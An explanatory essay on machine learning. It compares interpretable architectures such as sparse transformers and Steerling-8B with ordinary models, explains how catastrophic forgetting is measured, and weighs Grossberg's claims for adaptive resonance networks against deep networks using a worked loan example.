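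The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark and another to its type, and a later step copies the type to the end of the string. In another circuit, the model computes how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this signal and make the model close the list wrongly. Both the model and ordinary models of similar ability made this mistake, which is strong evidence that the researchers had understood the circuit.

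But each circuit took a researcher about a day and covers one tiny task. The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues consider them "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". In July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reported that people can explain a substantial fraction of the remaining connections one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models. This strengthens the case that sparse models are readable but doesn't reduce the computing they need.

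Milder restrictions hurt performance less. In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) separated parts of the computation that transformers normally mix together. In a model with 29 million parameters, the strictest separation raised the prediction loss by 8%, and the version they recommend raised it by 2.5%.

Concept bottlenecks can be applied to language models too. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) reports that its models are competitive with black boxes at classifying text, and also presents a version that generates text. The company Guide Labs has since taken the idea much further with Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). An ordinary transformer processes the text, and a concept module then splits the result into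 three parts: known concepts from a library of over 33,000, concepts the model found by itself, and a remainder. The score of each possible word is exactly the sum of their contributions.

The table compares its scores with those of ordinary models of about the same size. The last column averages seven benchmarks, including the three shown.

| Model | Training compute | Exam questions (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Harder mathematics (MATH) | Average |
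|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 8.0 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 45.9 | 13.1 | 4.3 | 48.2 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 65.9 | 70.3 | 31.4 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 63.7 | 67.5 | 19.1 | 67.3 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 65.4 | 48.7 | 16.0 | 60.0 |

Madsen and colleagues call Steerling competitive because it comes within about 10% of its peers' average with less training. That average includes LLaMA2, from 2023. LLaDA is more similar to Steerling because it also fills in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right. It scores ten points higher than Steerling with about twice the compute. On two coding benchmarks, Steerling solves 8.5% and 11.0% of the problems. After all the models are trained further to follow instructions, Steerling trails LLaDA by 21 points on a different set of six benchmarks.

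Steerling is also only partly readable. About 88% of each prediction passes through the concept module, but that share includes unnamed concepts, up to 128 of which can be active at once alongside 32 named ones. The transformer that selects the concepts is as opaque as any other. Guide Labs' own paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), describes Steerling as "not a fully transparent model". A forum post, *Steerling-8B*, also raises the worry that training concepts to match labels could make a model look interpretable when the concepts don't drive its decisions. The word scores are an exact sum of contributions, so removing a concept's contribution changes them, which partly answers this worry. But a concept's label may not describe all the information the concept carries, a problem image bottlenecks share.

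As of December 2026, no comprehensible model competes with the leading language models in open-ended writing, coding or mathematics. The models that people can trace in detail perform tiny tasks in Python. Steerling does far more, but it is well behind ordinary models of its size from 2024, which are far behind today's best.

### What a fair test would need

The table of Steerling's scores can't show how much of the gap comes from making the model interpretable, because the models also differ in their data, training compute and age. A fair test would compare Steerling with an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same data with the same compute and tuned with equal effort. Madsen and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on small models with and without the concept module. The module made the models slightly worse, and the difference didn't grow as compute increased a thousandfold.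 But the largest of these models used about a thousandth of Steerling's compute, and nobody has published a matching ordinary model for Steerling itself.

Interpretable models are hard to match in size to ordinary ones because their readable parts add parameters. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) compares several designs with the same backbone and identical training, but they have 4.9 to 9.8 million parameters, while the ordinary model has 4.2 million. Researchers should therefore compare models once at equal size and once at equal compute.

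They should also convert any gap in prediction loss into the extra compute needed to close it, since a small percentage gap can take much more compute to close. In the runs by Madsen and colleagues, the best loss of ordinary left-to-right models was proportional to compute^(−0.06). If the same rule held for Kerce and Fox's models, closing a 2.5% gap in loss would take about 1.5 times the compute (1.025^(1/0.06)), and closing an 8% gap would take about 3.6 times.

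The interpretable part of the model should be tested separately. Replacing the concepts with random strings would show whether their names matter, and people should be able to predict from the readable part how the output will change. For writing, judges should compare the two models' texts without knowing which model wrote which. For coding and mathematics, the problems should be newer than the training data. At Steerling's scale, training the matching ordinary model alone would require about 7.6 × 10²² arithmetic operations, roughly doubling the computation needed for training.

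## Measuring catastrophic forgetting

In an ordinary benchmark, each model is trained and tested once. If a bank later trains its model on new kinds of loan, the model may get worse at judging the old kinds, and a single test can't show this. Grossberg's criticism that deep networks forget therefore needs a separate test.

### How new training overwrites old learning

If gradient descent runs only on new cases, nothing stops its changes to the weights from raising the error on old ones.

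Even a model simple enough for anyone to read can forget old cases when it is trained on new ones. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the only old case has inputs (1, 1) and an outcome of 2. Weights of 1 and 1 fit it exactly. A new case has inputs (1, 0) and an outcome of 0. Its error depends only on w₁, so gradient descent on this case lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ at 1. The model now predicts 1 for the old case instead of 2. Weights of 0 and 2 would fit both cases, but training on the new case alone can't reach them because it never changes w₂.

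In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed how severe catastrophic forgetting could be, in an experiment described in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999). They trained a small network on 17 sums that involve adding one, such as 4 + 1, until it got them all right, and then trained it only on 17 sums that involve adding two. Its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People who learn a second list of word pairs forget the first list much more gradually.

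*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) says researchers had known that new training would disturb old learning, but some had expected the many small changes to mostly cancel out. It also points out that the same network can learn both the old and new tasks if their examples are mixed together, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the forgetting.

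A model that nobody updates after deployment does not forget, though its predictions may get worse as applicants change. Retraining from scratch on both old and new data also avoids forgetting, and van de Ven and colleagues report that companies tend to do this despite the cost. A bank with 10,000 loans can retrain most models quickly. Forgetting matters more when the old records no longer exist, when a device has to learn while in use, or when retraining is too expensive, as it is for large language models.

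### Backward transfer

To measure forgetting, researchers train a model on several tasks, one after another, and test it on all of them after each. R(i,j) is the score on task j after training on task i. Suppose the bank trains a network on car loans, then home loans, then business loans, and tests it on sets where half the borrowers defaulted, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50. The numbers are invented.

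| After training on | Car loans | Home loans | Business loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car loans | 0.90 | | |
| Home loans | 0.70 | 0.88 | |
| Business loans | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

With T tasks, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, define

backward transfer = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ (R(T,j) − R(j,j))

The sum leaves out the last task because the model has not trained on anything after it. For the bank's network, backward transfer is ((0.60 − 0.90) + (0.74 − 0.88))/2 = −0.22. Average forgetting, in its simplest form, is this number with the sign reversed, so the network has lost an average of 22 percentage points per old task. Backward transfer can be positive, for example if learning about home loans improves predictions for car loans.

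Now suppose a second model scores only 0.60, 0.58 and 0.59 on the three tasks just after learning each one, and ends with 0.58, 0.57 and 0.59. Its backward transfer of −0.015 suggests almost no forgetting, but its scores were low from the start and had little room to fall. Even after forgetting, the network still scores higher on all three kinds of loan.

The two measures fit together in a simple formula:

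final average = average score just after learning + ((T − 1)/T) × backward transfer

This gives 0.88 − 0.147 = 0.733 for the network and 0.59 − 0.01 = 0.58 for the second model. With all three numbers, readers can tell whether a model forgot little because it kept what it had learned or because it had learned little.

For example, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained networks to recognise handwritten digits in 20 tasks, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. Their method, GEM, stores some old examples and blocks any change to the weights that would raise the error on those examples. The table shows final average accuracy, then backward transfer.

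| Method | One pass through each task | Five passes |
|---|---|---|
| One network, tasks in order | 0.53, −0.08 | 0.43, −0.40 |
| A small separate network for each task | 0.56, 0.00 | 0.67, 0.00 |
| GEM | 0.86, +0.05 | 0.89, −0.02 |
| One network, all tasks mixed together | 0.83 | 0.89 |

The plain network forgot five times as much after five passes as after one. Its average score just after learning, calculated from the formula, was about 0.61 with one pass and 0.81 with five, so the score had further to fall after five. The separate networks forgot nothing but were much less accurate than one network trained on everything, partly because they couldn't share what they learned.

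### Why the figure depends on the test

The order of the tasks affects the result, because what a model forgets depends on what it learns next. If the bank trains the model on car loans last, the model can't forget them, but it may get worse at home loans instead. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2022) found in an experiment with rotated digits that the temporary losses at each change of task were larger when the tasks were less alike. Three tasks have six possible orders, but ten have over 3.6 million, so researchers usually have to sample a few.

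It also matters whether the model is told which task it faces. Van de Ven and colleagues distinguish three scenarios:

| Scenario | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Answer, knowing which task each case belongs to | Predict default, knowing that this is a car loan |
| Domain-incremental | Answer the same question as conditions change, without necessarily knowing which conditions apply | Predict default before and after a recession |
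| Class-incremental | Choose among a growing list of answers | Sort defaults by cause as new causes appear |

In the task-incremental scenario, a team can completely avoid forgetting by keeping a separate model for each task. In the class-incremental scenario, the model also has to distinguish classes that never appeared together in training, which is often much harder. A method may therefore show little forgetting in one scenario and a lot in another.

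The number of stored examples can also change how methods rank. In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's tests on 100 kinds of image, GEM's accuracy rose from 48.7% with 200 stored images to 65.4% with 5,120, while the accuracy of another method, iCaRL, rose from 43.6% to 50.8%. GEM was more accurate whenever the two had the same amount of memory, but iCaRL with 5,120 images was more accurate than GEM with 200.

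A model that scores well at the end of each task may still fail badly on old tasks while it learns the next one. De Lange and colleagues trained a network on 20 image tasks in turn and mixed stored old examples into each batch. After the last task, its average accuracy was 32.9%. The lowest accuracy on each old task since the network learned it averaged 3.6% when they tested every 1,000 training steps, and 0.5% when they tested after every step. The network had almost completely lost the old tasks and then partly recovered them. They call this temporary loss the stability gap. It can happen even if the network keeps training on all the old data along with the new, a situation that *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) examines.

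*Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) divides the largest drop in accuracy by the accuracy before the new task, so that models with different starting scores can be compared. A drop from 0.90 to 0.45 and one from 0.60 to 0.30 both count as 50%. Small drops are hard to interpret because the lowest of many noisy scores is low partly by chance. With 1,000 test cases and 90% accuracy, one score has a standard deviation of about one percentage point.

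The stability gap matters if the bank's model makes decisions while it learns, because applicants will suffer from the dips. The bank can avoid this by training a copy of the model and using it only after testing it.

A network can stop giving the right answers on an old task while keeping the internal features it needs for them. Researchers can check for this by freezing the network and training only a new last layer on the old data. They can also measure how quickly the network relearns the old task, a method French traces to the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus. Some networks that seemed to have completely forgotten a task relearned it very quickly, though later work found that others didn't. Both checks need a control, such as a network that never learned the old task, because training on the old data may teach the task from scratch.

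### Forgetting in language models

Developers usually train a language model on a huge collection of text and then train it further to follow instructions or specialise in a subject. Measuring what it forgets is harder than with the bank's three tasks, because outsiders rarely know what was in the original text. A task meant to be new may overlap with that text, and nobody can say when the model learned a given fact.

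Average scores also hide losses. If a model forgets one American president and learns another, its score stays the same. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared answers question by question, for almost 30 combinations of model and further training. The table shows how instruction training changed the answers of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), as percentages of all questions, corrected for guessing.

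| Kind of question | Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after |
|---|---|---|
| Culture (sport and film) | 25.3% | 3.9% |
| Science and technology | 5.9% | 15.1% |
| Mathematics | 7.3% | 19.3% |
| All | 10.8% | 11.4% |

The overall score hardly changed, although about one in ten answers had gone from right to wrong. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) also argues for counting these lost answers directly.

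Most of these tests are multiple choice, so some of the lost answers were only lucky guesses. If a model gets a share a of questions right and each has k options, the share it really knows is about

(k × a − 1)/(k − 1)

A score of 70% on four-option questions suggests that the model can answer 60% of them without guessing and got another 10% right by chance. A score of 55% on yes-or-no questions suggests that it can answer only 10% without guessing, so there is little to forget. *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026) uses this correction for guessing to show how much a model could forget on each of its benchmarks.

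Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of answers that go from right to wrong because of luck by multiplying the share of lucky guesses before training by the share of wrong answers afterwards. For a model that scores 70% both times, this is 10% × 30% = 3%. If 15% of its answers went from right to wrong, they would subtract this 3% and count 12% as forgotten.

This correction can be too small. Suppose the model knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest at random on each test. Even with no training between the tests, 40% × 1/4 × 3/4 = 7.5% of its answers would go from right to wrong. Subtracting 3% would leave 4.5% that looks like forgetting. Testing the unchanged model twice and counting the differences would show how much guessing contributes. Without this check, a loss of a few percent is weak evidence of forgetting, though Llama's 10.8% is probably too large for guessing alone to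 explain.

Measured forgetting also depends on how researchers ask the questions. Harmon and colleagues found that models trained further on computer code seemed to forget a lot when questioned in a chat format, largely because they buried their answers in code. They seemed to forget much less when the prompt included worked examples.

### Knowledge that is only hidden

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of unknown training data by inventing all the facts. They trained a new language model on biographies of 100,000 fictitious people, then taught it to answer questions about them. When they next trained it on questions about another 20,000 people, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps, and later recovered only to about 20%.

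To find out whether the model had lost the facts, Zheng and colleagues retrained copies of it on questions about half of the original people and tested them on the other half, so the retraining couldn't teach the facts in the test. Even after all the training on new people, a retrained copy answered 96% of the test questions correctly. The model had kept the facts but lost the ability to use them in its answers, which they call spurious forgetting.

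Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain one way this can happen. They divided the possible answers, such as home towns, into two groups. The model first learned about people from both groups of towns, and was then trained only on new people from group 2. Its recall of the group 1 facts collapsed, partly recovered even though it never saw those facts again, and then slowly declined.

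Questions about home towns are worded alike, so they produce similar signals inside the network. The quickest way to reduce the error on the new people is to push all these signals toward group 2 towns, which makes the answers for group 1 people wrong. In a simplified version of the network, even at the worst point, the network still ranked the right town first among group 1 towns for most group 1 facts. Once the network has learned the new people's towns individually, the shared push interferes, and further training removes most of it. Meanwhile, small changes to individual facts build up and cause the slow, lasting decline. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared push from the network's outputs, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

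They found the same collapse and recovery in OLMo 2 1B, a real language model, after training it on invented people. But when they trained it on real products and their manufacturers, the old facts never came back by themselves. They suggest that the shared push stayed useful there because the type of product helps predict the manufacturer. Removing the main direction of change from each set of weights restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. They tested only one pretrained model, so the pattern may differ in others.

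It matters to a developer whether a model has lost knowledge or still stores it but fails to use it, because hidden knowledge may be easy to restore. A user gets a wrong answer either way. Since hidden knowledge can resurface as training continues, a forgetting score also depends on when training stops. A test in the middle of a collapse would give a much worse result than a later one.

### Exact updating with ridge regression

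Some classical models can learn from new data alone and end up exactly as if they had trained on everything. Ridge regression is a linear model for numerical outcomes with a penalty on large weights. If x is the column of inputs for one case, x′ is the same list written as a row, and y is the outcome, then

minimising Σ(y − w′x)² + λw′w gives (λI + Σxx′)w = Σxy

adding a case changes Σxx′ to Σxx′ + xx′ and Σxy to Σxy + xy

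Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The weights depend on the data only through the two sums, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The bank can therefore add each new loan to the sums, delete the record and solve for w again. If the data has 20 columns, the bank has to keep only 230 numbers, however many loans it has seen.

In the earlier example with two weights, if the penalty is zero, the running sums for both cases give 2w₁ + w₂ = 2 and w₁ + w₂ = 2. The solution, w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2, fits both cases. Gradient descent on the new case alone had stopped at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. The model is the same, so the difference in weights comes entirely from the update method.

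This guarantee doesn't extend to logistic regression, which the usual scorecard uses. Logistic regression has no such pair of sums, because each case's effect on the solution depends on the current weights. The guarantee also fails if the bank adds a new column, because the bank can't compute that column's products with the others for loans it has deleted. The same problem arises if the inputs are features from a deep network and the network changes, although the method works for a last layer on top of a frozen network.

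Exact updating also doesn't guarantee good scores on old tasks. If high debt predicts default among car loans but repayment among business loans, a single set of weights can't fit both well. The score on car loans may then fall after the business loans arrive, making backward transfer negative even though the sums have lost no information. If conditions have changed, the bank may want the model to forget. It could multiply both sums by 0.9 each month so that old loans gradually count for less, but the result would no longer match ordinary retraining.

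### A fair comparison over time

Both models should see the same cases in the same order, with the same information about which task each case belongs to. They should also have the same memory limit, counting everything a method stores besides the model itself, such as the copy of the old network that some methods keep. The image network that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used has about 1.1 million weights, so a copy at four bytes per weight takes as much space as about 1,400 of the small training images.

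Each side should also get the same limit on computing, but be free to use less, since extra passes over the data can increase forgetting. Training times can differ widely. On one set of digit tasks, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's plain network trained in 11 seconds, GEM in 77, and a method that protects important weights in 179. Both sides should get the same tuning budget, and the team should choose settings on a separate sequence of tasks. De Lange and colleagues chose theirs by the final score over the whole sequence, which a bank can't do because it doesn't know next year's loans.

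The team should repeat the experiment with several task orders and random seeds. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) reports five runs, each with a different seed and a different division of the classes into tasks, and tests the models after every training step. Testing this often is practical because 1,000 random cases per task give nearly the same result as a full test set. The team should report the worst loss in each run as well as the averages. If one of two runs loses ten points on car loans and the other loses ten on home loans, the averages show a loss of five on each, although each run lost ten points on one type of loan.

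Finally, the team should retrain each model from scratch on all the data so far and use the result as a reference. The gap between the updated and the retrained model shows what sequential training costs, without blaming the model for tasks that conflict. For the bank, the AUCs might look like this:

| Model | Updated in order | Retrained on everything | Lowest score on old loans during updates |
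|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Network | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

With these invented numbers, a bank that cares only about prediction should prefer the network if it keeps its records and can retrain. If a bank has to delete old records and update the model as it goes, it should prefer the scorecard.

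## Adaptive resonance networks compared with deep networks

Adaptive resonance theory (ART) is an unusual test case because its inventor says that, unlike deep networks, ART networks don't forget and people can read what they have learned. If ART networks also predicted as well as deep networks, there would be little reason to use deep networks for the same tasks.

### Grossberg's claims

Grossberg (2020), in *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence*, argues that nobody can confidently use deep learning for urgent medical or financial decisions, because its predictions have no explanation and an unpredictable part of its memory can collapse during training. He lists 17 differences between adaptive resonance theory (ART), which he introduced in 1976, and backpropagation, the procedure that tells a deep network how to change each weight. These include ART's ability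 to learn without labels and to learn a whole database in one pass. Other researchers have tried to reduce forgetting in deep networks by slowing changes to important weights. Grossberg compares such repairs to epicycles, the extra circles that astronomers added to make the Earth-centred model of the solar system work better.

He also lists many applications of ART. The best known is a Boeing system for retrieving part designs, which engineers used in designing the 777. Others include classifying radar signals, controlling nuclear power plants, diagnosing cancer, verifying signatures, predicting the strength of concrete and grouping regenerated gladiolus plants. The list shows that engineers in many fields have used ART, but it contains no scores, so a reader can't tell whether another method would have worked better.

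In *Neural network models of autonomous adaptive intelligence and artificial general intelligence*, Grossberg (2025) repeats the main claims and adds that ART "beat other models in benchmark studies". He credits deep learning's success partly to huge databases and fast computers, but mainly to its use on problems that "any reasonable model can handle". Researchers could test this by checking whether an ART network with the same data and computers does about as well on those problems.

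In *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes*, an October 2024 message to a computational neuroscience mailing list, Grossberg criticised the award of the physics prize to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton. He called ART a universal solution to the problem of autonomous error correction in a changing world. Sara Solla, another researcher on the list, asked why AI still had unsolved problems if ART solved them all. "I would never claim that," Grossberg replied, adding that science is never done. Solla repeated her question, saying that he did advertise ART as a solution to every problem.

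Grossberg's reply doesn't explain why ART has remained marginal, because correcting errors as conditions change is what a bank needs from its model. The reply is otherwise reasonable, since a universal method of correcting errors wouldn't have to solve every problem in AI.

### How fuzzy ART learns

Fuzzy ART, probably the most widely used version, sorts cases into categories without using labels. The procedure below follows Brito da Silva, Elnabarawy and Wunsch (2019), in *A Survey of Adaptive Resonance Theory Neural Network Models for Engineering Applications*. The user first rescales every column to run from 0 to 1. The network then takes the cases one at a time:

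1. It codes the case a as I = (a, 1 − a). The numbers in I always add up to the number of columns, d.
2. It ranks the existing categories by |I ∧ w| / (α + |w|). Here w is a category's list of weights, ∧ takes the smaller number from each pair, the bars mean the sum of a list, and α is a small positive constant.
3. It takes the top category and calculates the match, |I ∧ w| / |I|. If the match is at least ρ, a threshold called the vigilance, the category accepts the case. Otherwise the network tries the next category.
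4. The accepting category moves its weights towards I ∧ w. With "fast learning" it moves them all the way. If no category accepts the case, the network opens a new one with w = I.

Suppose a bank uses two columns, debt and income, with fast learning and a vigilance of 0.85.

| Borrower (debt, income) | Coded input I | I ∧ w for category 1 | Match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 0.4) | | | Opens category 1 |
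| (0.3, 0.7) | (0.3, 0.7, 0.7, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.3) | 1.8/2 = 0.9 | Joins category 1 |
| (0.8, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9) | (0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3) | 0.8/2 = 0.4 | Opens category 2 |

After the second borrower, category 1 has the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.3). The first two weights are the lowest debt and income in the category. Subtracting the last two from 1 gives the highest debt and income, 0.3 and 0.7. The category is a box that runs from 0.2 to 0.3 in debt and from 0.6 to 0.7 in income.

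The side lengths of a box can add up to at most d(1 − ρ), which is 0.3 here, so a higher vigilance ρ produces smaller categories and more of them. In a simulation that Grossberg describes, an ART network sorted the first 20 letters of the alphabet into four categories at a vigilance of 0.5 and nine at 0.8.

ART should forget less than a deep network because its boxes can grow but never shrink, and each case changes only the box that accepts it. For example, a new borrower with high debt leaves the box for low-debt borrowers unchanged. In a deep network, one step of gradient descent can change weights that affect every prediction.

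### Adding labels and reading the rules

ARTMAP, the version of ART that learns from labelled cases, attaches an outcome to each category. If the category that accepts a case has the wrong outcome, ARTMAP raises the vigilance for that case to just above the match, so the category rejects it and the search continues. This step is called match tracking. If the bank's first borrower repaid and the second defaulted, ARTMAP would raise the vigilance to just above 0.9 and open a new category for the second.

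If both repaid, a person can read category 1 as a rule that predicts repayment when debt is between 0.2 and 0.3 and income is between 0.6 and 0.7. Grossberg has a good case here because the ranges come directly from the weights that ARTMAP uses, so the rule isn't a post-hoc explanation.

But the rules don't cover a borrower at (0.5, 0.4), who is outside both boxes. If the bank needs a prediction anyway, ARTMAP chooses category 1, which scores 0.78 in the ranking, over category 2, which scores 0.70. To work this out, a loan officer would have to know the ranking formula as well as the rules. That's manageable with two boxes and two columns, but with 20 columns each rule has 20 ranges, and the officer might have to compare hundreds of rules.

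### What the stability theorem proves

The original version, ART 1, accepts only ones and zeros as inputs. In 1987 Gail Carpenter and Grossberg proved that if a finite list of inputs keeps repeating under fast learning, the categories stop changing after a finite number of presentations. From then on, the network assigns each input to its category without a search.

The main reason is that when an ART 1 category accepts an input, it keeps only the 1s it shares with that input. A category that starts with twenty 1s can lose them but never regain them, so it can change at most twenty times.

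Carpenter and Grossberg also simulated ART 1 without its matching step to show the instability that the theorem rules out. They repeatedly presented four patterns in the order A, B, C, A, D. On every pass, the network put A in one category the first time and a different category the second time. With the matching step restored, A settled in one category. The simulation shows that ART 1 needs the matching step for stability, but it does not compare ART with a deep network.

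Brito da Silva, Elnabarawy and Wunsch define stability by two conditions: a category's weights never return to an earlier value after changing, and the number of categories stays finite even if inputs keep coming. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that an old input keeps its category or its prediction when new inputs arrive.

Extending the bank's example shows how these can change in fuzzy ARTMAP. Suppose both borrowers in category 1 repaid, and three new borrowers, at (0.12, 0.52), (0.2, 0.52) and (0.12, 0.6), default. The first matches category 1 at only 0.82, so ARTMAP opens category 3. The other two score slightly higher with category 3 than with category 1, so category 3 expands into a box from 0.12 to 0.2 in debt and from 0.52 to 0.6 in income.

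The original borrower at (0.2, 0.6) is now on a corner of both boxes. When a case lies in two boxes, the ranking formula places the smaller one first, which here is category 3, so ARTMAP now predicts that she will default. Category 1's weights haven't changed, but the prediction for her has gone from right to wrong, and this would count as forgetting under backward transfer.

Training ARTMAP on her record again corrects the prediction, but only by adding a fourth category for her alone. Match tracking raises the vigilance to just above 0.92, her match with category 3. Her match with category 1 is only 0.9, so her record can't return to that category.

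The theorem is therefore weaker than the claim that ART doesn't forget. Still, losses of this kind should mostly affect old cases that are similar to the new ones. That would be much milder than the total loss that McCloskey and Cohen found.

### Input order and the growth of categories

The categories also depend on the order in which the cases arrive, so the same records can produce different rules. Suppose three borrowers are at (0.2, 0.6), (0.3, 0.7) and (0.4, 0.8), and the vigilance is still 0.85. In this order, fuzzy ART puts the first two in one category. The third gets its own, because a box around all three would have sides adding up to 0.4, above the limit of 0.3. In the reverse order, the second and third borrowers share a category and the first is alone.

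Brito da Silva and colleagues call order dependence an open problem. One remedy is to train several networks on differently ordered data and combine their predictions by voting, but then a loan officer would have to read several sets of rules.

Noisy data makes ARTMAP create more rules. Some borrowers who look reliable will default because of bad luck. If one of them falls inside a box labelled "repaid", match tracking creates a separate category for that borrower. If a bank's 10,000 loans include 300 such defaults, ARTMAP could add up to 300 tiny categories, each predicting default for future applicants who resemble an unlucky borrower.

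This is overfitting, and Brito da Silva and colleagues say that fuzzy ARTMAP is prone to it. They describe a variant, Boosted ARTMAP, that creates fewer categories by tolerating some errors on the training data. But the original version learns offline, so it lacks one of ART's main attractions, the ability to learn from each case as it arrives.

### Accuracy and size on standard images

In *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP*, Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues (2026) trained fuzzy ARTMAP on four standard image datasets, using each image once and storing none. The table gives averages over three runs.

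| Images | Training images | Categories | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (USPS) | 7,291 | about 6,000 | 92.3% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | about 56,000 | 94.9% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 60,000 | about 57,000 | 80.7% |
| Handwritten letters (EMNIST-Letters) | 124,800 | about 114,000 | 80.8% |

On the three larger collections, ARTMAP created more than nine categories for every ten images. This is close to one category per case, which Brito da Silva and colleagues describe as an uncommon worst case.

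No one could read a model of this size. Each MNIST category consists of a range for each of 784 pixels, which takes 1,568 numbers. The whole network stores about 88 million numbers, compared with 47 million in the training images. With so many categories, ARTMAP is close to looking up the most similar training image.

These numbers also make ART's resistance to forgetting less impressive, because a deep network with the same amount of memory could store all 60,000 images and retrain on them whenever new ones arrived.

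Convolutional networks passed 99% accuracy on MNIST in the 1990s, so ARTMAP, at 94.9%, made about five times as many mistakes. But ARTMAP was trained on each image only once, as a plain list of pixels. Convolutional networks usually train on the images many times, and their design uses the fact that neighbouring pixels are related.

Cairns and colleagues also weren't trying to maximise accuracy. They were studying images altered to fool the network, and they chose a vigilance of 0.9 because it best resisted such attacks. They tried ten values from 0 to 0.9 and report poor accuracy below 0.5. A value between 0.5 and 0.9 might need far fewer categories for similar accuracy. The results are therefore weak evidence about how the two kinds of network rank, but they clearly show that readable categories don't guarantee a readable model.

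Images are a hard test for ART, and it may do better on tabular data. Grossberg reports that ARTMAP learned to distinguish edible from poisonous mushrooms with high accuracy. That result is little evidence of how ARTMAP compares with other methods, because smell alone classifies nearly all the mushrooms in the standard dataset.

Brito da Silva and colleagues directly compare ART with gradient-based methods once, in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. The ART system, TD-FALCON, learns considerably faster but needs a larger network.

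Researchers are still developing ART. *Deep ARTMAP* (2025) extends it to hierarchies of categories and describes ART algorithms as "typically immune to catastrophic forgetting", a more cautious claim than Grossberg's. Cairns and colleagues also cite recent work on deep learning that uses ideas from ART and doesn't use gradient descent.

### Neglect or inferior performance?

ART's supporters can argue that it has had far less attention than deep learning. Many more researchers have worked on deep networks, which also benefited from the "hardware lottery" because graphics chips happened to suit them.

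The hardware explanation is only partly convincing. An ART network can score all its categories at the same time, and Brito da Silva and colleagues cite versions of fuzzy ART that ran on graphics chips as early as 2007. Learning is harder to speed up, because each case may change the categories that the next one is compared with. Grossberg's own list of applications is also evidence against the explanation that ART was neglected, since engineers tried it in dozens of fields.

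There are also technical reasons to expect worse performance. In most ART networks a single category makes each prediction, and Brito da Silva and colleagues say this limits how well ART can represent complex relationships. Like logistic regression and GAMs, fuzzy ART works on raw pixels instead of learned features, which puts it at a disadvantage on images. Its disadvantage should be smaller on tables such as the bank's.

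Both explanations could be true. Poor early results may have discouraged the work that would have improved ART. Comparing today's ART networks with today's deep networks can't settle this.

An experiment could vary how much work goes into each kind of network. AI agents would improve an ART network and a deep network on the same datasets, with budgets of perhaps $10, $100 and $1,000 for each. ART specialists would choose the search ranges for the ART network, and a third party would hold the test data. If ART is behind because researchers have neglected it, the gap should shrink as the budgets grow. If the method itself is limited, a gap should remain after both networks stop improving.

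The datasets should include tables as well as images, and each network should get the images once as raw pixels and once as features from an existing deep network. If ART matches the deep networks only when given the features, its main weakness is that it can't learn them itself. It could then serve only as an interpretable last stage on top of a deep network.

The team should also test a hybrid. Brito da Silva and colleagues describe FasBack, which first learns as ART does and then adjusts some of its weights by gradient descent, partly to reduce the number of categories. They cite a conjecture that the division between the two kinds of learning is false. If the hybrid outperforms both ART and deep networks, choosing between them would matter less than finding the best way to combine them.

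To test forgetting, the team could compare the networks over time as it would any other pair of models, and add a nearest-neighbour model, which keeps every case. If ARTMAP needs almost as many categories as there are cases and is no more accurate than the nearest-neighbour model, its categories add very little.

Finally, the team should plot accuracy and forgetting against the number of categories, and mark how many rules the intended users can follow. Grossberg's case holds only if one network, at one vigilance setting, is readable, accurate and slow to forget. These goals may conflict. Low vigilance allows larger boxes and fewer rules, but larger boxes are more likely to overlap, and the borrower in the example lost her correct prediction because boxes overlapped.
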